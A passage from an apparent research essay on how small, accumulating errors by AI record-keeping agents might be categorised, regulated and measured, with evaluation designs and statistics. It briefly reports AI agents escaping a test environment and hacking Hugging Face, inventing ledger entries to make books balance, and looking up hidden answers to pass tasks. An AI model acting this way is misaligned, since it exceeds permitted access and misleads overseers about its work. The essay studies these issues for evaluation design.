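The case for a separate category based on causes is weak, because the same misreading can put a $20 invoice or a $200,000 one in the wrong account. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six ways AI leads to harm, based on more than 200 real cases. Three are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which is a side effect of using AI in a particular setting. A wrong tax code already fits this list as an AI failure, and if an accountant approves it, it is also a failure of human oversight.

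A better argument for a separate category is that small, scattered errors and large single errors need different methods of detection. Suppose 4.8% of a file's 100,000 records contain small errors, and one bad command has also spoiled 20 records. A random sample of 300 records will contain about 14 of the small errors, which is enough for a decent estimate of the total, but it has only a 6% chance of including any of the 20 spoiled records. An alarm that goes off when a command changes many records at once would catch the bad command and none of the small errors. But some large errors trigger no alarm either, like the invented entries that made the books balance in AccountingBench, so the need for sampling depends as much on whether an error triggers an alarm as on its size.

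The remedies also differ. A firm would normally restore a backup after a bad command, but last week's backup of the supplier file contains nearly all the wrong entries in today's. Restoring it would remove about two errors and erase a week's work. Catching small errors requires routinely comparing records with outside sources, which a firm has to keep paying for even in months when nothing has gone wrong.

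### How other fields separate small losses from large ones

Banks use the term operational risk for losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. They sort these losses into seven types, one of which, "execution, delivery and process management", covers problems such as data-entry mistakes and missed deadlines. In 2002, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, collected data on about 47,000 losses of at least €10,000 from 89 banks. Execution, delivery and process management made up 35% of the losses and 29% of the money lost. Damage to buildings and other physical assets made up 1.4% of the losses but 24% of the money lost. The data covered 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks.

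Bank regulators also distinguish expected losses, the amount a bank loses in an average year, from unexpected losses, which it has to survive in a very bad year. Their current standard uses each bank's average annual losses over ten years but normally ignores any loss below €20,000. It treats losses with a common cause as a single loss. If a bad vendor filter produces 400 wrong orders that cost €100 each, the bank records one loss of €40,000. If an agent makes 400 unrelated mistakes of the same size, none of them counts. So banking is a precedent for measuring clerical errors, but its threshold excludes the small, unrelated ones that this category would cover.

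Insurers set aside money for "attritional" losses, the ordinary claims that arrive all year, separately from major losses such as hurricanes. At Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, attritional claims cost 48.4% of premiums in 2022 and 48.3% in 2023, while major claims cost 12.7% and 3.5%. Attritional claims were therefore about four fifths of the total in 2022 and more than nine tenths in 2023, though a worse year for disasters would lower that share. Attritional claims are so steady that an insurer can predict them from its own recent claims. Insurers can learn very little about the next big hurricane from a few years of claims, so they use simulations and much longer records.

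A category of harm can be useful even if it holds a minority of the harm. In disaster policy, the United Nations calls frequent, local, low-severity disasters "extensive risk" and rare, severe ones "intensive risk". Its 2009 global assessment found that in 12 Asian and Latin American countries, 0.7% of local disaster reports accounted for 84% of the deaths and 75% of the destroyed houses. These losses were even more concentrated than those in Laban and colleagues' documents. The UN still kept extensive risk as a category because small floods and landslides repeatedly damage homes and roads in places with no insurance, and because better drainage or building rules can prevent much of that damage.

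Environmental law states the idea most clearly. American rules from 1978 told federal agencies to consider "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The White House office that wrote those rules withdrew them in 2025, but European law still requires authorities to assess how a project would affect a protected habitat in combination with other projects. These laws compare the combined effect with what the habitat can bear, so they don't produce a share of total loss. For polluted rivers, American regulators calculate the largest daily load of a pollutant that would still meet the water standard, keep a margin of safety, and divide the rest among the sources. Suppose a river can take 100 kg of phosphorus a day and 50 farms each release 3 kg. Together the farms exceed the limit by half, though none comes close to it alone. An auditor's threshold for accumulated misstatements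 works similarly.

### When every step looks acceptable

The river example assumes someone knows the limit. Philosophers have studied harder cases, in which nobody can detect the effect of a single step.

In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so it seems sensible to take the money every week. Eventually he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero. Quinn concluded that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look worthwhile when he gets there.

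A firm could drift in the same way by dropping one more check each month. Each cut saves a few hours and makes no visible difference to the accounts, and after three years nobody checks anything. Quinn would advise setting a limit beforehand, such as a maximum error rate of 2% in sampled records. The firm is better off than the self-torturer, though, because it can usually bring the checks back.

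Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) replied that neighboring settings must differ in how much they hurt. If the man rated his pain many times at each setting, the averages would differ, even if he couldn't tell the two apart in a single comparison. On this view, his mistake is to treat a tiny increase in pain as zero, and he could avoid it by judging each step accurately. That is right in principle, but accurate judgment can require very large samples. If dropping a check raised the share of wrong records from 4.8% to 5%, a firm would need to sample about 180,000 records before the change and 180,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A fixed limit on the total is much easier to enforce.

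In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that turns up the current on every victim's machine by an imperceptible amount. Together they put all the victims in severe pain, though no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit argued that each torturer still acts wrongly, since an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

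Suppose a thousand firms share the same thousand customers, and each firm's agents waste one minute of each customer's time a year with wrong bills and lost messages. Every customer loses nearly 17 hours a year, although no firm is responsible for more than a minute of that.

Replying to arguments like Parfit's, Shelly Kagan (2011) argued that if a thousand presses take someone from no pain to severe pain, at least one press must make a difference the victim would notice. Nobody knows which press that is, so each carries some chance of real harm, and that chance is enough to make the press wrong without considering the whole set. The billing example is simpler, because each firm wastes 1,000 minutes in total and could find this by adding up its own effects. The philosophers disagree about whether to judge the act or the set, but a firm that looks only at its effect on one customer gets the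 wrong answer on either view.

### What current AI rules would count

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some companies to report incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes definitions that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published for governments to use.

| Definition | Harm required | Can small errors count together? |
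|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Any harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, as a "series of events" |
| OECD, "serious AI incident" | Death, or a serious form of those harms | Yes, if the result is serious |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Not stated |
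| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |

The OECD's ordinary definition would cover almost everything in the supplier file that costs someone money, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report it.

The European rules are stricter about severity. *Article 3* of the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which in principle includes frequent small harms. The duty to report, however, depends on how serious the harm is. According to the draft guidance, this has an "important filtering function" because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Reportable property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price and leave the property unfit for its purpose. It isn't clear how to apply that to a ledger, which has no purchase price.

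The guidance could still cover some accumulated errors. One of its examples of a reportable breach is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from certain groups, a pattern that shows up only over many decisions. Its examples of irreversible disruption include "loss or corruption of essential records", such as patient data or civil registries, when nobody can reliably restore them. If agents gradually filled a national registry with wrong entries and overwrote the originals, that could qualify. Similar damage to a private firm's supplier file almost certainly wouldn't.

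A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days after it or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, or within two days if the incident irreversibly disrupts infrastructure. Because these deadlines run from the time of awareness, an error that nobody notices never triggers them.

In late 2026, the duty probably applies to very few systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the duty's starting date, but the duty covers only high-risk systems. In July, the European Union postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text, shows that the delay includes nearly all of the section that defines which systems are high-risk.

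SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is narrower. The harm has to arise "from a single incident" in which one of the most powerful models gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. If agents paid the wrong supplier 200 million times and each mistake cost $10, the total would be $2 billion, twice the law's threshold. It still wouldn't count, because the loss didn't come from a single incident and mistaken payments aren't on the list.

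The law also leaves out some dramatic failures. After OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In November, a state report recommended broader incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes these proposals, which are not yet law.

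SB 53 is a law about catastrophes, so there is no particular reason for it to cover tax codes, but GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. That evidence includes incident reports, companies' published safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but the frameworks and summaries also focus on catastrophic risk. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A reader who took a short list of incidents as a measure of the harm AI does would miss any damage that built up slowly.

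This is a gap in AI rules more than in the law as a whole. European data protection law already requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct errors in it. Securities regulators tell companies to count accumulated misstatements, and a tax office can charge interest on five years of small underpayments. These rules apply to the record whether or not an agent edited it. They give agencies and firms a reason to correct errors, but they don't show how many of those errors came from agents.

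### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, had collected more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses by October 2025. Hoffmann warns that because the database relies on journalists, it contains too many attention-grabbing cases and probably too few dull ones. Her method for studying the cases also requires a direct link between the AI system's behavior and the harm. She adds that some harms, such as the effect on students of relying too much on AI, are hard to record in such a database because they don't happen as separate events.

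A wrong tax code would appear in an incident database only if somebody noticed it, traced it to an agent, told a journalist and persuaded the journalist to cover it. If each step had a 10% chance of happening, one such error in 10,000 would get in. If one large failure in five also got in, equal numbers of each in the database would mean that 2,000 small errors had occurred for every large failure. These rates are invented, but they show why a database's contents can't settle which kind is more common or which does more harm.

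In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The figure is rough, and Cyera has a reason to find many cases because it sells protection against such failures. Without the number of tasks that agents completed safely, the count can't give a failure rate, but the cases could help a firm decide what to look for in its own records.

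### The case against

A skeptic could say that accumulated small errors are ordinary unreliability under a new name and don't need their own category. Pan and colleagues show how much of reliability engineering carries over to AI agents, including ways to list possible failures, test systems under stress and track repeated failures over time. Engineers can treat retraining a model or tightening its permissions as a repair, then check whether failures become less frequent. Older methods also estimate how many faults remain in a program.

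The objection is right about the causes and most of the mathematics, but a count of an agent's failures covers only new errors. Even if a perfect agent replaced the current one, every old mistake would remain in the file. An engineer could also measure how many errors remain and how long they go uncorrected, so the category's main use would be to make sure that somebody asks for those figures.

Another worry is that the category would distract people from severe risks. Regulators have few people who understand AI, and in 2026 they have had to deal with agents that broke into other companies' systems. If every wrong tax code became a reportable incident, those people would spend their time on minor errors instead of severe incidents. The Commission's filter exists for that reason. Treating the category as a step toward the speculative argument that small harms will add up to an existential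 catastrophe could make the distraction worse.

But counting small errors doesn't require reporting each one. A firm could check a random sample of its records once a year and publish a single figure, and accountants and auditors could do this without taking anyone away from work on cyberattacks or weapons. The two kinds of reporting would still compete to some extent for money and political attention. If a government could fund only one new reporting scheme for AI, the possibility of very large losses would be a good reason to choose the one for severe incidents.

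The most technical objection is that average costs can be very misleading. Suppose every error costs at least $10, and the chance that an error costs more than x dollars is (10/x)^a. The larger a is, the rarer large losses are.

| | a = 3 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) error | $13 | $19 |
| Average error | $15 | $110 |
| Share of total cost from the worst 1% of errors | 5% | 66% |

The typical error is similar in both files, but in the second a few very large losses account for most of the money lost. An accountant who sampled 100 errors from that file would probably miss the largest ones, so the sample average would usually be well below $110. Multiplying that average by the number of errors would then badly underestimate the total.

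This problem is a reason to separate small losses from large ones, as insurers do. In the second file, errors below $1,000 make up more than 99% of all errors and 37% of the total cost. They average $41, and with a sample of 400 the firm could normally estimate that average to within about $8. It would need another method for the remaining 63%, such as asking what would happen if an agent paid the firm's largest supplier twice. Nobody has measured how the costs of agents' errors are distributed, so the true share from small errors could be much higher or lower than 37%.

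The split also depends on knowing how much harm an error will do, which sometimes nobody knows. The supplier firm's missing note about phoning may never do any harm, or a fraud could make it more harmful than all the other mistakes together. If the firm sorted errors only by the harm they had done so far, the missing note would count as small until the fraud and large afterward. The firm would do better to record the kind of error, how long it lasted and how someone found it, and add the harm once it is known. It could then see how many other notes were still missing from the file, whichever category the fraud ended up in.

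## How could evaluations measure accumulation?

A firm can work out how long an error lasted only if it knows when the error began. Most agent benchmarks lose that information because they restore the original files after every task. To measure accumulation, a test has to leave the agent's mistakes in place between tasks, and evaluators have to estimate how many mistakes remain undetected.

### What to report

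Chen and colleagues found throughout their survey that researchers learn less from a single pass-or-fail result as tasks get longer. For an agent that maintains records, evaluators could instead report seven measures. In the examples, which come from the firm with 4,000 suppliers, nobody corrects any errors.

| Figure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow per action | New errors divided by the agent's changes | 1 in 500 |
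| Inflow per record | New errors per month divided by records | 0.2% a month |
| Error stock | Share of records that are wrong on a fixed date | 2.5% after a year |
| Dwell time | Time from the error to its correction | Ten months so far for the bookseller's tax code |
| Reach | Later items that relied on the error | Every tax calculation since February |
| Repair cost | Time to fix the entry and everything built on it | Ten minutes for the entry alone |
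| Split by size | Share of total harm from errors below a chosen limit | Unknown |

Both inflow figures are necessary because an agent can make each change carefully and still make far too many changes. The full dwell time is unknown for errors that are still in the file when the test ends, but leaving them out would make the typical error look short-lived. The results should list these errors separately, with their ages.

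Reach is probably the hardest figure to measure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter or a wrong ID can carry over into later tables and plans, which then agree with one another but are all wrong. The harness therefore has to log which entries the agent read before it wrote each new one. Wang and colleagues used a 38-field form for each failed run, with fields for where the mistake began, which later steps reused it and what anyone did about it. A firm could adapt this form for its own records.

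Evaluators should set the cutoff between small and large errors before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could choose a cutoff that makes either kind seem to cause most of the harm.

### Tests that keep the agent's mistakes

DELEGATE-52, AccountingBench and SlopCodeBench are carry-forward tests, in which each job starts from whatever the agent left behind. Scores may fall over time because the later jobs are harder, rather than because errors have accumulated.

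Froger, Bettini and colleagues at Meta addressed this problem in *No Reset* (2026) by giving agents every task twice, once in a fresh session and once in a sequence of up to 40 tasks. They used two existing benchmarks: GAIA2, which tests personal assistants on a simulated phone, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software. Because the task and the grading are the same both times, any consistent difference in scores must come from what the agent carried over from earlier tasks.

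On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their fresh-session scores, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. GPT-5.4 became less reliable on the software tasks even though its average score on them fell by only 0.2 points. The share of these tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

Froger and colleagues also traced a small error from one task to the next. An agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across three models, runs with such a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the tasks.

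Starting each software task from the project's official code made the comparison fair, but it also meant that faulty code from one task never reached the next, even though the agent kept its conversation and its own files. GAIA2 did keep wrong calendar entries and messages, but its tasks don't explicitly depend on each other. In an office, a wrong entry often causes harm through work that depends on it. Evaluations could capture this by using jobs that build on earlier jobs. For comparison, the tester could give a second copy of the agent the same job with a correct version of the file it builds on.

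Round-trip tests such as DELEGATE-52 take less work to create because nobody has to write a correct answer, but they miss any mistake that the reversal removes. For example, if an agent adds a new supplier with the wrong bank account and then reverses the task by deleting the supplier, the test doesn't detect the error.

### Comparing the whole file before and after

A more direct method is to copy the entire database before and after a task, list everything that changed, and compare the list with the changes the task required. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) used this method for 224 tasks in copies of four office programs, including Slack and Google Calendar. An agent failed if it changed anything the task didn't require, apart from a few fields such as timestamps.

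Some benchmarks are more lenient. *AgentSkiller* (2026) compares databases in a similar way but requires only that the agent's changes include all the necessary ones. On that condition alone, an agent asked to correct a supplier's tax code could also delete the note about phoning before any change of bank details and still pass.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, checked for wrong, missing and extra changes in 507 tasks from five simulated businesses, with 20 attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of attempts and GPT-5.4 passed 65.4%. They also sorted the failures by their most obvious symptom. A wrong change to the records was the main symptom in 2.0% of Opus 5's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's, which works out at 0.7% and 2.9% of all attempts. So two agents with almost the same score differed by a factor of four on the symptom that matters most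 for accumulation. (Failures with a different main symptom may have left wrong records too.)

This method needs a complete list of correct changes, which is hard to write when a request is vague. Both benchmarks also start each attempt with a clean database. But a tester could run the comparison after every job in a carry-forward test to date each error and link it to a particular action.

### Longer batches and simulated companies

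Zhao's paired test, which puts the same opening steps in a short task and a long one, would also work for office records. An agent would process a batch of 100 emails, and then the same 100 at the start of a batch of 400. The tester would compare the records after the hundredth email in each run. If the longer batch had produced more errors by that point, harder emails couldn't be the reason. The comparison can show whether larger batches make an agent less accurate, but not how long the errors last or how far they spread.

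Evaluations that simulate a company run for much longer. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), agents ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, choosing products, setting prices and dealing with late or returned orders. Three people with no experience of running such a shop did the same. The main score was the money left at the end.

| Who ran the shop | Final assets (RMB) | Orders | Fines per order (RMB) | Orders with a problem |
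|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 | 0.60 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 59,460 | 1,929 | 0.67 | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52,930 | 3,251 | 0.34 | 9.2% |

The human participants finished with almost four times as much money as the best agent, mainly because they sold far more. But a larger share of their orders went wrong than of GPT-5.6 Sol's. We can therefore learn very little about small errors from final assets, even though the simulation lasts a year and mistakes can have lasting effects.

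The results also varied a lot between runs. Qwen3.7-Max had only three runs with this harness, and their standard deviation was 55% of the average, which leaves a standard error of about 32%. That is too large to detect small errors that together reduce profits by a tenth.

Other simulations have the same limitation. *YC-Bench* (2026) reduces a year of running a startup to its final funds, and *CEO-Bench* (2026) tracks a startup's cash over 500 days. YC-Bench does show one way errors persist. The agent can see only its last 20 turns, so if it doesn't write down which clients try to cheat it, it repeats the same costly mistake. Simulations like these could measure accumulation fairly easily if someone also audited the company's records every simulated month.

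### Estimating the errors nobody found

A tester can know the correct value of every entry in a simulation, but nobody does in a real file, and reviewers miss some of the errors. According to *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a way in 1972 to estimate how many errors are missed. In his method, someone plants known errors in a program, and other people look for errors without knowing which ones are planted.

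Suppose a firm plants 50 errors in a copy of its supplier file, and reviewers find 35 of them (70%) along with 70 real errors. If they also found 70% of the real errors, the file has 70 / 0.7 = 100 real errors, and they missed 30. With numbers this small, the true number of real errors could easily be anywhere from about 80 to 125 through chance alone.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. If reviewers find 70% of the planted errors but only 35% of the real ones, there are 200 real errors instead of the estimated 100. The planted errors should therefore imitate mistakes that agents have made in real files. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and fix errors, combines 14 types of planted error with errors that arose naturally. A tester can use such a mixture to check whether planted and natural errors are equally hard to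 find.

McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, recommends planting errors of every severity. He also warns that people forget to remove planted errors or make new ones while removing them. A false bank account left in real records could be expensive, so it is better to plant errors in a copy.

Evaluators should not tell a language model reviewer how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99 when it was given the number in advance, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20.

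Another method estimates the number of errors without planting any. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked. Researchers began applying the method to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40 errors. If she also found half of all the errors, the total is 30 / 0.5 = 60. The two reviewers together found 50 different errors, so about ten remain unfound.

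The estimate can be badly wrong unless the reviewers search independently, all errors are about equally easy to find, and every item on their lists is really an error.

| Situation | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Half the errors are obvious and half are hard to see | 50 | 50 | 41 | 61 | 100 |
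| Both reviewers are copies of a model that can't see 40 of the errors | 30 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 100 |
| Each reviewer adds ten false alarms | 50 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 60 |

In the third row, the copies search independently among the errors they can see, so nothing in their lists suggests a problem. The estimate is right for those 60 errors but leaves out the other 40. Two different models may also find too many of the same errors. When models and experts appraised cancer research papers in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), the models tended to point out the same limitations, while the experts pointed out different ones. A person and a model would probably be a better pair than two models.

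False alarms inflate the estimate because two reviewers seldom report the same one. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares this with wildlife surveys that identify animals from DNA, where a laboratory mistake can create a "ghost" animal that never appears again and makes the population look too large. For supplier records, someone should check each reported error against the original invoice before calculating the estimate.

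Researchers disagree about how useful the method is with only two reviewers. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48 combinations of reviewers and errors. The best version was Chapman's formula, which allows for reviewers of different ability and corrects a bias in small samples:

estimated errors = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

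Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of errors on both. For lists of 40 and 30 with 20 in common, the formula estimates 59.5 errors in total. Using the estimate to decide whether to reinspect a program worked better than never reinspecting. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates are substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also expected low estimates, because real inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions.

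These findings are compatible, since a rough figure can be enough to decide whether to look again. It seems safest to treat a two-reviewer estimate as a minimum, provided someone has removed the false alarms.

### How many correct edits are enough?

Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent gets fewer than one edit in 1,000 wrong. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of n correct edits in a row would be 0.999^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3,000. So about 3,000 edits without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. If the agent makes one error, showing the same thing takes about 4,750 edits.

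An agent can easily fail such a test even if it is accurate enough. An agent that gets one edit in 2,000 wrong has half the maximum allowed error rate, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 edits without an error. A developer who expects that error rate should plan a much larger test.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the 3,000 edits come from 30 runs of 100, and the agent either gets a whole run right or misreads the format and gets all of it wrong. The test then has 30 independent results instead of 3,000, and even a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 10%. When errors in the same run are only partly correlated, a common approximation multiplies the required number of edits by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of edits per run and r is the correlation. With 30 edits per run and a correlation of 0.1, the developer would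 need about 11,700 edits.

Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than attempts at new tasks. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model. After accounting for the repetition, they calculated a standard error of 1.9 percentage points for Opus 5's score. Only about 610 independent attempts would have given the same precision. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) similarly groups its results by the 145 errors planted in scientific manuscripts, since many reviews of one error mostly show how hard that error is to spot.

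### Checking agents that are already at work

No test covers everything an agent will meet in an office, so a firm also has to check its real records. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 74% of the working agents it studied relied mainly on human evaluation. But if people check only the entries that seem suspicious, they learn little about the others.

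*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate in the work nobody reviews:

error rate left = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of work reviewed)

Suppose 1% of an agent's entries are wrong, and an accountant catches 60% of the errors by checking the most suspicious 20% of entries. The error rate among the other entries is 1% × 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5%, which is still half the original rate even though she caught most of the errors. The firm needs to know the overall error rate to use this formula, so it has to check some entries at random.

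Random checks also show whether an automatic monitor works. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a simple monitor that withheld an agent's answer after repeated tool errors or when the answer contained a number the agent had never seen. With three open models, it reduced the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer by 4 to 24 percentage points. But it did so only by giving fewer answers, since the ones it withheld were no more likely to be wrong than answers picked at random.

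A firm should also test its alarms. Wu validated checks in his personal assistant by breaking things on purpose to see whether the checks detected the faults.

Control charts help a firm tell a real change from ordinary variation. Walter Shewhart introduced them in 1924 for telephone equipment made by Western Electric. An inspector plots the number of faults in each sample and investigates when the number exceeds a limit, usually three standard deviations above the average.

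For the supplier agent, an accountant might check 400 random changes a month. At one error in 500, a sample would contain 0.8 errors on average, and four or more would exceed the chart's limit. If the error rate rose tenfold, the first month's sample would have a 96% chance of exceeding the limit. If the rate only doubled, the chance would be about 8% a month, so the firm would typically need a year to notice. A control chart is therefore better at detecting a sudden jump in errors, such as one caused by a faulty software update, than a slow decline in accuracy. Adding up each month's excess over the average would reveal a small, lasting rise sooner.

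Clustered errors can also make a chart misleading. In tests of self-driving cars, a safety driver sometimes had to take over, and Waymo's rate of takeovers per mile seemed to fall between 2017 and 2019. When Pan and colleagues accounted for clustering in the takeovers, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

Error budgets come from site reliability engineering, an approach Google developed for keeping large online services running. A team decides how much failure it will accept, and if it uses up that allowance, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes the same for agents:

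error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

If the supplier agent makes 50,000 changes a year and its target is 99.8%, its error budget is 100 errors a year. The firm would let the agent do more on its own while plenty of the budget remains, and people would review more of its work as the budget runs down. This is a proposal, and the framework's value in practice is still unclear.

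An error budget counts only the errors that somebody finds, so a firm can stay within it by checking less. It also resets every year, although the old errors stay in the file. If the budget allows 90 errors a year, an agent can stay within it and still leave 450 in the file after five years. SEC staff warned companies about this way of counting, which is called the rollover method. A firm that uses error budgets should base them on random samples and set a separate limit on the total number of errors in the file.

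### Comparing agents with people, and using agents for repairs

In a fair comparison, the clerks and the agent have the same file, emails and deadlines, and both have their work checked. If an accountant spends ten hours a month reviewing the agent's entries, the clerks' entries should get ten hours of review as well. The clerks should also know the job, because a comparison with beginners would make the agent look better than it is.

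In a second comparison, the tester would give the finished file to an agent to repair, then count the errors it fixed, the correct entries it spoiled and the hours people spent checking its work. Repairs can be difficult. In *ClawForge* (2026), agents had to find a wrong task in a simulated office system, remove it and add the right one. Every model succeeded less than 17% of the time. They often removed the wrong task without adding the right one, or added the right one but left the wrong one in place. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better, but a test should still check that the agent both removed the error and added the correction.

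### A test for the supplier agent

A company that sells an agent for maintaining supplier records could combine these methods in a test that covers three months of work.

1. Programmers and accountants create a fictional company with 4,000 suppliers, along with the emails and invoices behind 12,500 changes. A program knows the correct value of every field on every day.
2. They plant 200 errors in the starting file, based on mistakes that agents have made in real ones.
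3. The agent works through the three months five times, keeping its file and notes from one day to the next. It does so five more times with a correct file and correct notes every morning. The difference in new errors shows how much earlier mistakes cause later ones.
4. After each job, software compares the whole file with the previous version and with the correct one. It logs every new error, the action that caused it and the later entries that relied on it.
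5. In one of the carry-forward runs, an accountant checks the file for two hours a week, as she would at work. The planted errors and the agent's own errors both have known dates, so her corrections give the correction rate and the dwell times.
6. A team of clerks does the same three months of work once.
7. Accountants estimate what each error would have cost. A repair agent and an accountant then each try to fix a copy of the agent's final file.

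At one error in 500, each run would produce about 25 new errors. If errors are independent, comparing one run with the clerks' work would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in the number of errors. It couldn't reliably detect a 20% difference.

The cost depends on wages and on the price of the model. The figures here are assumptions.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
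| Creating the fictional company | 200 hours at $80 | $16,000 |
| Ten agent runs | 125,000 changes at 5 cents | $6,250 |
| Clerks' work | 625 hours at $40 | $25,000 |
| Checking, pricing and repairing errors | 100 hours at $60 | $6,000 |
| Total | | $53,250 |

That is reasonable for a company with hundreds of customers, but not for the supplier firm, which could fix its hundred errors a year one by one in about 17 hours. The firm could instead have an accountant compare 400 random entries with the original documents every three months. At five minutes per entry, each check would take about 33 hours and cost $2,000.

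A three-month test is too short to show the full error stock. Suppose the file started clean and staff fixed 2% of the wrong records each month. If 0.6% of the records were wrong at the end of the test, the stock model predicts that the share would rise to 9.4% in the long run. A developer that advertised only the 0.6% would mislead its customers, even though the figure is accurate. The results should include the inflow and correction rates so that customers can calculate the long-run stock.

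The developer could improve its results in other ways without improving the agent. The agent could lower its error rate by leaving difficult invoices in the queue, or it could ask a person about every doubtful entry, which shifts work to the customer's staff. The results should therefore include unfinished work and the time people spent answering questions. The tester should also inspect on random days, because a developer that knows the date can have the agent tidy the file the night before.

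An agent can also find ways to cheat without its developer's help. In a pilot run with a faulty setup, Froger and colleagues found that agents learned from early tasks to look up the correct solutions in the project's hidden history. By the third task, they succeeded every time. This never happened in separate sessions, because each reset deleted what the agent had discovered. In the supplier test, the answer key and the list of planted errors therefore have to be on a computer the agent can't reach.

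A developer can fairly train an agent on long sequences of work, because what it learns can carry over to other kinds of tasks. Froger and colleagues trained a small model on sequences of assistant tasks, and its success rate on sequences of software tasks rose from 25.6% to 42.0%, although the training included no software tasks. But training the agent on the fictional company used in the test would be cheating, because the agent could learn which suppliers have planted errors. To prevent this, an independent tester would have to create new suppliers, emails and errors for every test, and keep them secret until the agent had finished.
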